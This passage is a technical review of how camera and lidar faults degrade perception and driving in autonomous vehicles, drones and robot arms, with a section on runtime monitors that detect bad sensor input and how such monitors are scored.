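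Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher scores on clean data also scored higher on damaged data, while Kong and colleagues found that more accurate models often kept a smaller share of their clean score. Both can be true because the findings use different measures. A detector that drops from 80% to 56% keeps 70% of its score, and one that drops from 60% to 48% keeps 80%, but the first still scores higher on damaged data. For a vehicle that has to detect a pedestrian in fog, the score in fog matters more than the share retained. The difference in measures does not explain why several recent segmentation models, including GFNet, made more errors than the older baseline on damaged KITTI data.

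*MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies ten kinds of corruption to lidar and camera data from nuScenes. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites it as showing that robustness depends strongly on how a detector combines sensor data. Many current detectors convert camera and lidar data into a shared map seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when either sensor's data is missing or corrupted, and proposes a module to handle this. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) applies the same method to systems that draw detailed road maps, using 13 combinations of lidar and camera corruption. It also lists RoboBEV, an earlier benchmark for bird's-eye-view perception.

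Detection models that combine camera and radar data can still perform badly when the camera data is corrupted. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such designs with eight kinds of camera corruption and three kinds of radar corruption. Even moderate camera corruption caused severe performance losses, while radar corruption had less effect, particularly on object detection. The paper attributes this mainly to designs in which the camera dominates, though there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a disturbed radar scan. The paper frames the corruption as adversarial, but accidental corruption of camera data would presumably hurt a camera-dominated design too.

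It is difficult to tell how much detectors have improved since 2023. *Repair Before You Fuse* points out that benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data, how severely they do so and how they calculate the score, so results from different benchmarks cannot be compared. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the 27 kinds of corruption from 2023, which allows comparison with older detectors, but designers have had three years to adapt their methods to that test.

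### Vision-language models

Stable scores on corrupted images can also mean that a model makes little use of the images. In DriveBench, a test by Xie and colleagues, vision-language models scored about as well without images as with them, so a model could look robust just by guessing from the question.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests models on a task closer to driving, predicting the vehicle's path from corrupted sensor data. The scores measure how far the predicted path deviates from the correct one and how often it would lead to a collision. Systems based on vision-language models withstood most kinds of corruption better than systems without language, but their robustness is still inadequate, according to the paper.

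There are at least two possible reasons for their advantage. They may recognize objects in corrupted images better because they have trained on far more images, or they may depend less on the images, as in DriveBench. On an ordinary stretch of road, continuing straight ahead at the same speed gives a nearly correct path without any camera. Running the same models on black frames would help separate the two explanations, because a system that uses its cameras should then do much worse.

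*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition that includes damaged driving images, notes that most evaluations of driving models still use clean or narrowly controlled data. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on models with at most 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because larger ones may be too slow or expensive to run in a car. One of these smaller models, Alpamayo-1.5, outputs driving actions as well as answers.

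That study covers calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose camera damage reduces the accuracy of those predictions to 60% while the stated confidence stays at 90%. A planner that relies on the stated confidence would then allow for 10 wrong predictions in 100 when there are actually 40. If the confidence also fell to 60%, the planner could respond by slowing down, even though the model was no more accurate.

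### Training on damaged images

The most obvious remedy is to train a network on damaged images. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) tried this with traffic signs from Germany, Belgium and Italy in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*. They simulated 13 camera failures in 103 settings and trained three kinds of network, each once on clean images alone and once on clean and damaged images. The networks sorted signs into eight or nine broad categories, such as white circular signs, which is easier than identifying each sign.

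The networks trained on damaged images did better on nearly every kind of damage and also made fewer errors on clean images. The table compares the best network of each type.

| Signs | Clean test images | Errors after clean training | Errors after training with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| Italian | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Belgian | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

Part of this improvement may come from the extra training rather than from exposure to camera failures. The damaged training set contained every clean image plus 103 altered copies of each, and both types of network went through their training set ten times, so the second type processed 104 times as many images. A fairer comparison would give the first type the same amount of training, with ordinary variations such as shifted and rescaled signs.

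Atif and colleagues also trained the MobileNetV2 network on clean images of Italian signs plus images with one type of failure at a time. Training with dirt raised its accuracy on the worst dirt setting from 74% to 96%. For 12 of the 13 failures, adding images with the same failure as the test helped most. The exception was condensation, for which images of a broken lens helped most. Atif and colleagues conclude that a network needs training on many types of failure to withstand them all.

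Even the 96% is probably too high for real dirt. The test used different signs from the training but the same 36 dirt pictures, so the network could have learned to ignore those particular specks. Training on 26 of the pictures and testing on the other 10 would show whether it can also ignore dirt it hasn't seen.

Some types of damage remained difficult even for networks trained on them. In the worst ice setting, accuracy on Italian signs was 89%, because the ice covered large parts of some signs.

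### Repairing data and training with missing sensors

Another approach is to repair the data before it reaches the detector. This appeals to manufacturers because they can add repair software to an existing detector without retraining the whole system. The software can smooth out noise or sharpen a blurred edge, but anything it fills in where mud covered the view is a guess. If it fills that region with a convincing image of empty road, the result could be worse than leaving an obvious gap.

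Some recent methods repair the detector's internal data instead of the image. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, add a small network that corrects a combined detector's bird's-eye view before the last stage draws the boxes. It suppresses areas affected by a faulty sensor and strengthens weak signs of objects. They report gains of 4.4% in mean AP in low light and 1.2% when cameras drop out. The module has only 3.3 million parameters and is easy to add, but the 1.2% gain makes up for little of the accuracy lost with a camera. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* examines a similar idea, adjusting how much attention a vision-language model pays to the image while it answers.

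Designers can also prepare a network for missing data by hiding some of it during training. Blanking out the camera in some training examples forces the network to learn to find objects with lidar alone. *SARFusion* (2026) cites the detector CMT as an example. Another detector, MoME, has separate parts for camera data, lidar data and both together, and sends each possible object to one of them. SARFusion makes a similar choice for each object but also uses the condition of the whole scene, since fog affects everything while a local fault may hide only one car.

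Training a network with a sensor blanked out prepares it for a sensor that sends nothing, but not necessarily for a frozen or misaligned image, which still looks like valid data. A network that has learned to switch to lidar when the camera image is black may still rely on a sharp image that is half a second old.

Kong and colleagues tested a milder version, hiding a random share of the lidar points during training. They also varied the size of the cells into which the network sorts the points. The results below are for segmentation on KITTI data. Clean accuracy is the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas for each class.

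| Training | Mean corruption error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 62.8% |
| Ordinary, with varied cells and hidden points | 96.1 | 62.7% |
| Mixed scenes | 86.0 | 69.2% |
| Mixed scenes, with varied cells and hidden points | 83.2 | 68.1% |

Mixing scenes means cutting regions out of one lidar scan and putting them into another. This produces impossible streets, but it reduced the corruption error by 14 points and also improved clean accuracy. Hiding lidar points and varying the cells together reduced the error by only another 3 or 4 points. Varying the cells accounted for more than half of that reduction in ordinary training and about half in training with mixed scenes. Hiding lidar points therefore helped much less than making the scenes more varied.

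### Carry-over to other damage and to real faults

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that was not in its training data. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds, and training on several kinds slightly reduced its performance in some cases. Similarly, in the traffic-sign tests, training on a given failure was nearly always the best preparation for that failure.

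The lidar results are more encouraging. Kong and colleagues trained models on scans with points hidden at random, rather than copying the damage in their test. This lowered the average error across the eight kinds of damage, and so did training on mixed scenes, which don't imitate fog or crosstalk either. But mixing scenes did not help with wet ground, where the points on the road disappear. In the 2023 study with 27 kinds of damage, several ways of varying the training data made the detectors only slightly more robust. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is still uncertain how far this kind of training helps in general.

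*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tries to make detection robust through the network's design, without retraining it for specific kinds of damage. This would help on the road, where nobody can list every fault in advance. *SARFusion* notes that many existing methods focus on a predefined list of corruptions or on the failure of a whole sensor. *Robo3D* also leaves out combinations of damage, although mild faults can be dangerous together.

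There is some evidence that simulated weather is a reasonable substitute for real weather in these tests. In the 2023 study, detectors' performance on simulated weather was consistent with their performance on real recordings, although a gap remained. The gain that Gohari and colleagues achieved with YOLOv8 suggests that training on real fog can also help.

Evidence for faults inside the camera is much weaker. Ceccarelli and Secci, and Atif and colleagues, created all their failures with software and did not test their networks on images from broken cameras. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap. Engineers could mount a faulty camera next to a working one of the same model, drive both along the same road, and transfer the labels from the good images to the bad ones after correcting for the difference in position. If training on artificial faults also improves a network's performance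 on the faulty camera's images, the gain extends to that real fault.

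## Simulated driving and robot tasks with failing cameras

A steering error changes what a vehicle's camera records next. If a scratched lens makes a car steer one degree too far left, the car is 0.9 metres off its line after 50 metres, and its camera records the road from an unusual angle. A network trained mostly on recordings of good driving was trained on few such images, so its next error may be larger. A test on recorded images can't show this effect, because the network's output doesn't change the recorded car's path.

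Other errors do no harm because they are brief. If a detector misses the car ahead in a random 10% of frames, it misses five in a row in only about one in 100,000 five-frame sequences, and a tracker can fill shorter gaps using the car's last known position and speed. If a crack in the lens hides the same one car in ten in every frame, the detector's recall is the same, but the tracker never receives a detection of the hidden car.

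*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) compares several driving networks by both kinds of test. One measures path error, the average distance between the planned path and a recorded one. The other gives a driving score in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. The network BridgeAD had a path error of 0.71 metres and a driving score of 50. TCP-traj had a larger path error, 1.70 metres, but a better driving score of 60.

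When BridgeAD received blank images in a test on recorded drives, the collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. This low rate can be misleading because each new plan started from the safe position of the recorded car. In a simulator, where a car's mistakes affect its later positions, a different driving program crashed in 94% of runs when given black images.

### The Florence simulations

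That figure comes from Ceccarelli and Secci's experiments with a CARLA driving program that receives one front-camera image of 384 by 160 pixels and the car's speed. It marks five points on the image for the car to follow, and a simple controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. The program has no lidar or second camera to use if the front camera fails.

The simulated town had 50 other vehicles, 30 pedestrians and only T-junctions. The car had to reach a destination straight ahead, one turn away or several turns away, in sunny, cloudy or rainy conditions. A run failed if the car hit something or took longer than it would need at an average of 10 kilometres an hour. Ceccarelli and Secci made 150 runs with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures, which lasted the whole run. The 2,700 runs add up to about 80 hours of driving.

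The car had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens led to the most collisions. These results are a selection from 4,800 runs that Secci and Ceccarelli (2020) had described earlier in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. The table converts their percentages back into numbers of runs with a collision.

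| Images | Sun (51 runs) | Cloud (51 runs) | Rain (48 runs) | All (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Strong noise | 17 | 17 | 17 | 51 |
| Blur | 24 | 32 | 29 | 85 |
| Black | 48 | 48 | 45 | 141 |
| White | 50 | 49 | 46 | 145 |

The driving program's training images included blur and noise, but both still caused many crashes. The blur averaged over squares of 12 by 12 pixels, and 12 pixels is 7.5% of the small image's height. The noise was speckle noise, which is normally larger in brighter pixels. At the strength in the table, a pixel's typical error would be as large as its value, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.

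The effect of some failures depended heavily on the weather. Multiplying the brightness by 2.5 led to 35 collisions in 51 sunny runs but did much less harm in the darker images from cloud and rain. One picture of ice on the lens led to 3 collisions in the sun and 22 in the other two conditions. Testing in only one kind of weather could therefore have made the same ice seem either nearly harmless or seriously hazardous.

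### Turns, black images and dead pixels

Most collisions happened in turns. With many of the failures, the car could still avoid a vehicle directly in front of it but could not find the right path through a junction. A large object ahead fills many pixels, so it can remain visible even when the edge of the road is no longer clear.

A few runs succeeded on straight roads even with black images, because the car drove forward blind and nothing was in its way. At most 9 of the 150 black-image runs can have succeeded, since 141 ended in a collision. These successes reflect the route and the traffic rather than the car's ability to see, so black-image runs on the same routes are a useful baseline for every other failure.

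A crash and a timeout also lower the success rate equally. Some of the Florence runs timed out because the car braked for another vehicle and never set off again. Secci and Ceccarelli count these as safe failures, which is reasonable in a simulator, though a car stopped in traffic can also cause an accident. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a similar problem with mobile robots. A robot that correctly stops in front of a gap too narrow to pass gets the same result as one that fails.

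In the Florence paper, Ceccarelli and Secci draw two different conclusions from the runs with 200 dead pixels. They call the driving program robust against them in one passage, but in another they cite the number of collisions in the same runs as evidence that even visually small failures affect driving. The 2020 paper has almost the same sentence about 50 dead pixels, although there was only 1 collision in 51 sunny runs with them, the same as with clean images.

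The 2020 paper lists the five best and five worst failures in each kind of weather, which allows a partial check. With 200 dead pixels, the car had 1 collision in the rain, the same as with clean images. This failure is not among the five best in sun or cloud, so it must have caused at least 3 collisions in the sun and 2 under cloud, for a total of at least 6, compared with 4 for clean images. It is not among the five worst in sun or cloud either, so it caused at most 17 collisions in each. The program was clearly robust in the rain, but these limits are too wide to settle which reading is right overall.

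### Driving with a camera and lidar

Later experiments tested whether a second sensor helps. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected faults into a system that combines camera and lidar, and counted safety violations. The system tolerated minor visual disturbances to the camera well, and repeated runs gave consistent results. The effects of snow, ice, raindrops, mist and dust on the lens varied greatly.

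Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. They used Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes, and damaged the data from the camera, the lidar or both throughout each route. Their network, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the camera and lidar data is, gives damaged parts less weight and relies more on the healthier sensor. It learned to do this from artificially damaged data, using the software's record of the exact location and severity of the damage.

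The table gives driving scores, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding an undamaged sensor to a damaged one did not raise the score when the two were combined with fixed weights. TransFuser, an established design that learns how to combine the two sensors, did much better, and VG-SAF scored highest in all three conditions. However, scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, and each result came from only three runs. VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser is therefore less certain when only one sensor is damaged, though it is convincing when both are.

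The network that used only the damaged camera completed 73% of the route on average, but its driving score was only 18 because it committed so many infractions. In one example with darkened images, TransFuser mistook roadside gravel for road and drove off the road in a bend, while VG-SAF stayed on it. Tao and colleagues observed that faults affecting the whole image tended to make TransFuser leave the road, while faults affecting only part of it, such as mud, led to collisions.

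VG-SAF's reliability estimate hardly changes when colours are shifted, though it is unclear whether such shifts affect its driving. When a signal is lost completely, the network can no longer estimate which parts of the data are reliable, and Tao and colleagues recommend a separate sensor check or a fallback for that case. The test used the same general kinds of damage as the training, with different routes and severities, so VG-SAF may perform worse with an unfamiliar fault.

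### Drones

A drone can tolerate some image noise if the rest of its navigation works. *ProtoVis-Nav* (2026) reports simulated flights in which a drone had to find a target. Camera noise lowered the success rate from 50.8% to 49.5%, while errors in the drone's estimated position and heading lowered it to 46.4%. The strengths of these disturbances are not comparable, so the result does not show that position errors are generally worse. The drone also failed in nearly half of its undisturbed flights, which leaves less room for a camera fault to lower the success rate.

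*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) simulated a drone that follows lines and reads QR codes, aided by vision-language models of different sizes. Performance collapsed in a degraded environment, but the large models did better. Larger models also take longer to answer, and a drone keeps moving while it waits.

### Robot arms

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on simulated tasks with damaged images. It then added a restoration network that tries to reconstruct the clean image before the model receives it. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts by π0.5 on the LIBERO-10 tasks and by SmolVLA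 on the Meta-World tasks.

| Damage | π0.5 | π0.5 with restoration | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 58 | 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 33 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 28 | 35 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 20 | 41 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 21 | 32 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 40 | 43 |

Black lines over half the image reduced π0.5's success rate from 90% to 2%, and restoration brought it back to 87%. Under Gaussian noise, restoration lowered π0.5's success rate from 87% to 79%, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this case among the recoveries. Restoration also lowered SmolVLA's success rate on clean images by 11 points. If black lines over 20% of the image were the only damage, restoring every image would raise SmolVLA's overall success rate only if the lines affected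 more than about a third of its attempts. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching restoration on only when software detects damage.

The recovery from the black square should be interpreted with some caution, because the restoration network had trained on one successful attempt at each of the same tasks, with the same types of damage. It may partly have learned what normally lies behind the square.

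A sharp image from the wrong angle can reduce a robot's performance as much as a damaged image. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%. Knocking a camera mount could therefore make a robot fail at most of its tasks, even if the camera is undamaged.

Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in an image, show a similar contrast between missing and slightly wrong data. In *WorldSketch* (2026), a mobile robot with an arm succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts with 10% of the depth pixels missing, compared with 20 of the same 30 with clean data. With a typical error of 2 centimetres in every pixel, it succeeded in only 4. Most of the loss came from the robot's incorrect model of its surroundings rather than from clumsy movements. The test replayed earlier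 answers from a language model, so the robot could not point its camera again to fill a gap.

In a related tabletop test, a depth error of 1 centimetre reduced success from 75% to 28%. Replacing each depth value with the median of a five-by-five-pixel square raised success to 68%. For independent, bell-shaped errors on a flat surface, this filter cuts a typical error of 1 centimetre to about 0.25 centimetres. It would help much less if neighbouring pixels in a real camera had the same error.

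Evidence from physical robots is scarcer. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that noise, dead pixels, motion blur and changed lighting often caused ordinary models to make errors about the edges of objects or how far a task had progressed. It proposes training the model on the disturbances that harm it most.

### Lasting and brief faults

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes permanent faults, which remain until someone repairs the part; transient faults, such as a single flipped bit; and intermittent faults, such as a loose connection that fails only when warm. The faults in the Florence runs lasted from start to finish, as a cracked lens would, so those runs cannot show how many bad frames in a row a car can tolerate.

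The longer a camera fails on a bend, the further a car can stray from its path. Suppose a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour loses its camera just as the road begins to curve with a radius R of 30 metres, and the car continues straight ahead. After a distance s, it is √(R² + s²) − R metres from its proper path. A loss of 0.3 seconds, or three frames at ten frames a second, puts it 10 centimetres off. After 2 seconds it is 4.3 metres off, which is more than the width of a lane. The same 2-second loss might have no effect on a straight road.

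*Borrowed Eyes* (2026) reports real flights in which a small drone relied on a four-legged robot's camera to determine its position. People walking between the two blocked the view for more than half a second 36 times, and the camera found the drone again every time. During each gap, the drone received no position updates and flew on its inertial sensors, which measure its own motion. It typically drifted only 2.8 degrees from the centre of the camera's view.

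Brief losses are more dangerous when the planner treats areas with no detections as free space. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes simulated drones that tried to fly through foliage they temporarily failed to detect, and some got stuck. A short fault can also have a lasting effect if it disturbs the timing of later images, as happened when NASA's Mars helicopter lost a single frame.

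Realistic tests of both kinds of fault need software that controls how damage changes over time. The tool by Possenti and colleagues can keep a pattern such as a crack identical throughout a burst of bad frames while generating new random noise for each frame. A useful closed-loop experiment would vary the length of these bursts from one frame to the whole run and start them on both straight roads and bends.

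### What simulators leave out

Most of these experiments add the damage to a finished, computer-generated image. The image has not passed through a real lens, sensor or image signal processor, so the fault can't interact with those parts as it would in a vehicle. Ceccarelli and Secci left out flare because it depends on the sun's position and the car's movement. Like the detector tests, the simulations omit failures that produce no image, so they do not show what the car would do if frames stopped arriving.

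Simulators that use neural networks to generate images from real recordings look more realistic. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores*, they still need too much computation for the many runs required to find the point at which a vehicle's behaviour changes, and it is difficult to certify that the shapes and distances in their scenes are correct.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real computing hardware to a simulated road. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test that delays sensor data, shifts the recorded position of a sensor and flips bits in the processors during driving. If data arrives too late for the perception software to use, the system treats it as a dropped frame. Such a test can reveal timing faults that a simulator misses if it pauses while the driving program calculates its next move.

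## Tests of monitors that detect bad sensor input

The simulated car in the Florence experiments kept driving when it received black images because none of its software checked them. A runtime monitor performs such checks while the vehicle is moving. It can examine the sensor's data, the neural network's internal values or its outputs, and can raise an alarm or reject a result. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) names simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because a simple component is easier to make reliable.

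### Simple checks

The simplest monitors work without recognizing anything in the image. A frame counter test compares each frame's number with the previous one. A gap means a frame is missing, a repeated number means the camera sent the same frame twice, and a lower number means frames arrived out of order. A checksum detects changed bits, and a 32-bit checksum misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases.

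A brightness check raises an alarm if the average pixel value is too close to 0 or 255. The limits have to allow for an unlit country road, where a working camera may produce a nearly black image. The check is more reliable if it also uses the time of day and the exposure setting, since a long exposure at noon should never produce a black frame.

A common sharpness check calculates, for every pixel p with neighbours a, b, c and d:

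L = 4p − (a + b + c + d)

The Laplacian, L, is close to zero in smooth areas and large at edges, so L has a low variance in a blurred image. Noise also raises the variance. If each pixel has an independent random error of 5 levels, L has an error of √20 × 5, or about 22 levels. A noisy, blurred image taken in the dark can therefore have as high a variance as a sharp one taken by day.

A frozen-frame test checks for identical successive images, which random noise makes very unlikely. If the noise has a typical size of 2 levels, a pixel in a motionless scene keeps the same value from one frame to the next about 14% of the time, and the chance that 100 pixels all do so is less than 1 in 10^80. Pixel values can still repeat in areas that are completely black or white, where the noise is cut off. They can also repeat in compressed video, because the encoder often copies unchanged areas from the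 previous frame, so the test works best on data that has not yet been compressed.

### Detectors of dirt and camera faults

Engineers can also train a network to recognize damage. The tile-based detector by Das and colleagues estimates how much of each part of the image is soiled, and a similar network could identify the type of fault, such as blur or banding. Knowing the type is useful because the vehicle can wash off mud by itself but needs a workshop for a cracked lens. Such a network needs many labelled examples, but real recordings of internal camera faults are scarce. A network trained on artificial stripes instead may not recognize the stripes from a real failing sensor.

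In a single image, mud on a camera lens can look like a brown wall. As the vehicle drives past a real wall, the wall moves across the image over several seconds, while mud stays in the same place. A detector can therefore look for areas that hardly change during driving. It has to ignore the vehicle's bonnet, which is easy because the bonnet's position is known, and a cloudless sky, which is harder.

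NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* needs no examples of damage. It records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour while the camera is healthy, then compares live images with this reference. NVIDIA designed it to recognize a blocked or fogged lens, loss of focus, abnormal exposure, a lost connection and heavy packet loss. At startup, the monitor treats every camera as untrusted until a run of frames has passed the checks. After that, it reports a change only if the condition persists, so that brief glitches do not switch a camera's status back and forth.

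The documentation describes this design but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. According to the documentation, users should repeat the learning step whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes. This requirement suits a fixed camera in a factory better than one on a car, whose scene changes constantly. Frozen frames are not on the list of faults, and a sharp, well-exposed frozen frame would match the learned reference.

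### Monitors on a network's input, inner values and output

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first monitor uses other sensors, not the image, to check whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for a normal landing, because the network is only meant to work within that range.

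The second monitor calculates the input image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). If any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

The third monitor checks values inside the network. During preparation, the software records these values for training images in which the network found the runway correctly. It sorts them into groups and draws the smallest box that encloses each group. If each image had only two values, one box might extend from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first and 1.0 to 1.5 in the second. A new image with values 0.4 and 1.9 would fall outside that box, and the monitor would reject the network's answer unless another box contained the image's values.

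A monitor can also check only the network's output. The simplest version rejects answers with low confidence, but it misses wrong answers that have high confidence. Other monitors compare the outputs of several networks, or check whether the boxes around objects have plausible sizes and do not flicker from frame to frame.

### The 2021 benchmark

Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors in their 2021 benchmark, using 79 datasets that covered all five of their kinds of unusual input. The monitors guarded a LeNet, a small image classifier of a design from the 1990s. To compare them, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

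MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For a monitor meant to detect wrong answers, TP is the number of wrong answers it rejects and FN is the number it accepts. TN is the number of correct answers it accepts and FP is the number it rejects. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that decides at random scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor rejects 40 of those wrong answers along with 95 correct ones. The monitor then has 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 95 false positives and 855 true negatives, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.45. Its decision is right for 89.5% of the images. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be useless but still right for 95% of the images.

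MCC can also measure how well the classifier and monitor perform together. On clean images of traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.64. The classifier made few mistakes on these images, so the monitors had little to correct, and every correct answer they rejected lowered the score.

The monitors' results on damaged images varied widely. One monitor scored 0.81 on heavy snow but −0.28 on heavy fog, where reversing all its decisions would have worked better. Testing it only on snow would have made it look excellent. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were overall no more accurate than random guessing.

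The benchmark is less informative about sensor failures than its size suggests, because its printed tables omit the results for noise and anomalies, the two categories that cover grainy and black images. The researchers published their code, so others could repeat those tests. It is also unclear how well the results apply to larger networks, whose inner values may separate normal from damaged images more clearly than LeNet's do.

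### Unusual input and wrong answers

Many monitors detect input that differs from the training data, but a network can classify an unusual image correctly and a normal one incorrectly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which brightening images lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. A monitor that rejected all these images would discard mostly correct answers and reduce the system's availability.

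Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector of unusual input, using their knowledge of which test images were unusual. When the unusual images showed unknown objects, for which every answer is wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because the classifier also made errors on normal images. When the unusual images were altered, such as by blurring, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

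The share of a network's errors that a perfect detector of unknown objects misses depends on the mix of images. If the network gets 5% of normal images and every unknown object wrong, then in a test with 1,000 normal images and 1,000 unknown objects, the detector misses 50 of 1,050 errors, or about 5%. With only 10 unknown objects per 1,000 normal images, it misses 50 of 60 errors, or 83%. Unknown objects are probably much rarer on the road than in such tests, so the detector would catch a smaller share of errors there.

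The runway experiment measures the same problem for damaged images. The table, calculated from the results of Dario and colleagues, shows what percentage of wrong answers and what percentage of correct answers each monitor rejected.

| Images | Network's answers that were wrong | Input monitor: wrong / correct answers rejected | Inner-value monitor: wrong / correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
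| Undamaged | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Fog, mildest | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, strongest | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Gaussian noise, mildest | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

At the mildest noise level, the input monitor caught every error because it rejected almost every image. Its MCC would be about 0.03 at that level. In all five rows, it rejected wrong and correct answers at nearly the same rate, so it detected the noise and dense fog but gave little indication of whether the network's answer was correct.

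The inner-value monitor was more selective on undamaged and foggy images, but under noise it rejected a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network, so anything that disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor.

They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because the damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for fog, since the system is not intended for use in bad weather, but less convincing for mild noise, because every camera has some. The training images came from Google Earth and probably contained little noise, so setting the monitor's limits with images from the real camera might avoid many of the false alarms.

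On undamaged images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems. The test was strict because it counted a runway box as an error if it overlapped the true one by less than 70%. A network that makes fewer errors might also be easier to monitor.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, propose training a monitor on how damage to an image affects a classifier's accuracy, rather than on how unusual the image looks. They add haze, blur and other damage to images of German traffic signs in many combinations and strengths, and measure the classifier's accuracy for each combination. Images from a combination with more than 90% accuracy might be labelled "normal operation", and those from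 a combination with less than 20% "emergency stop". The monitor, a second network, then learns to predict the label from the image.

This monitor would ignore harmless damage, as it should. But it gives the same label to all images with the same damage, including images of easy signs that the classifier still identifies correctly. Its output is therefore more useful for deciding how fast to drive than for rejecting individual classifications.

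### False alarms per hour

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a monitor unusable in a vehicle. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them raises 108 false alarms an hour. Researchers often compare monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 1,080 false alarms an hour for each camera.

The usual remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, and would occur about once in 9,300 hours. Waiting for the third frame delays the response by only 0.07 seconds.

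False alarms are rarely independent, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. A white lorry that fills the image can trigger a brightness check for several seconds. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and 0.1% of frames cause a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 108 false alarms an hour then come in about 11 groups, with an average of ten frames each.

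| Alarms in a row required | False reactions an hour, independent alarms | False reactions an hour, grouped alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10.8 | none |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 8.7 | 0.07 s |
| 10 | practically 0 | 4.2 | 0.3 s |
| 24 | practically 0 | 0.96 | 0.77 s |

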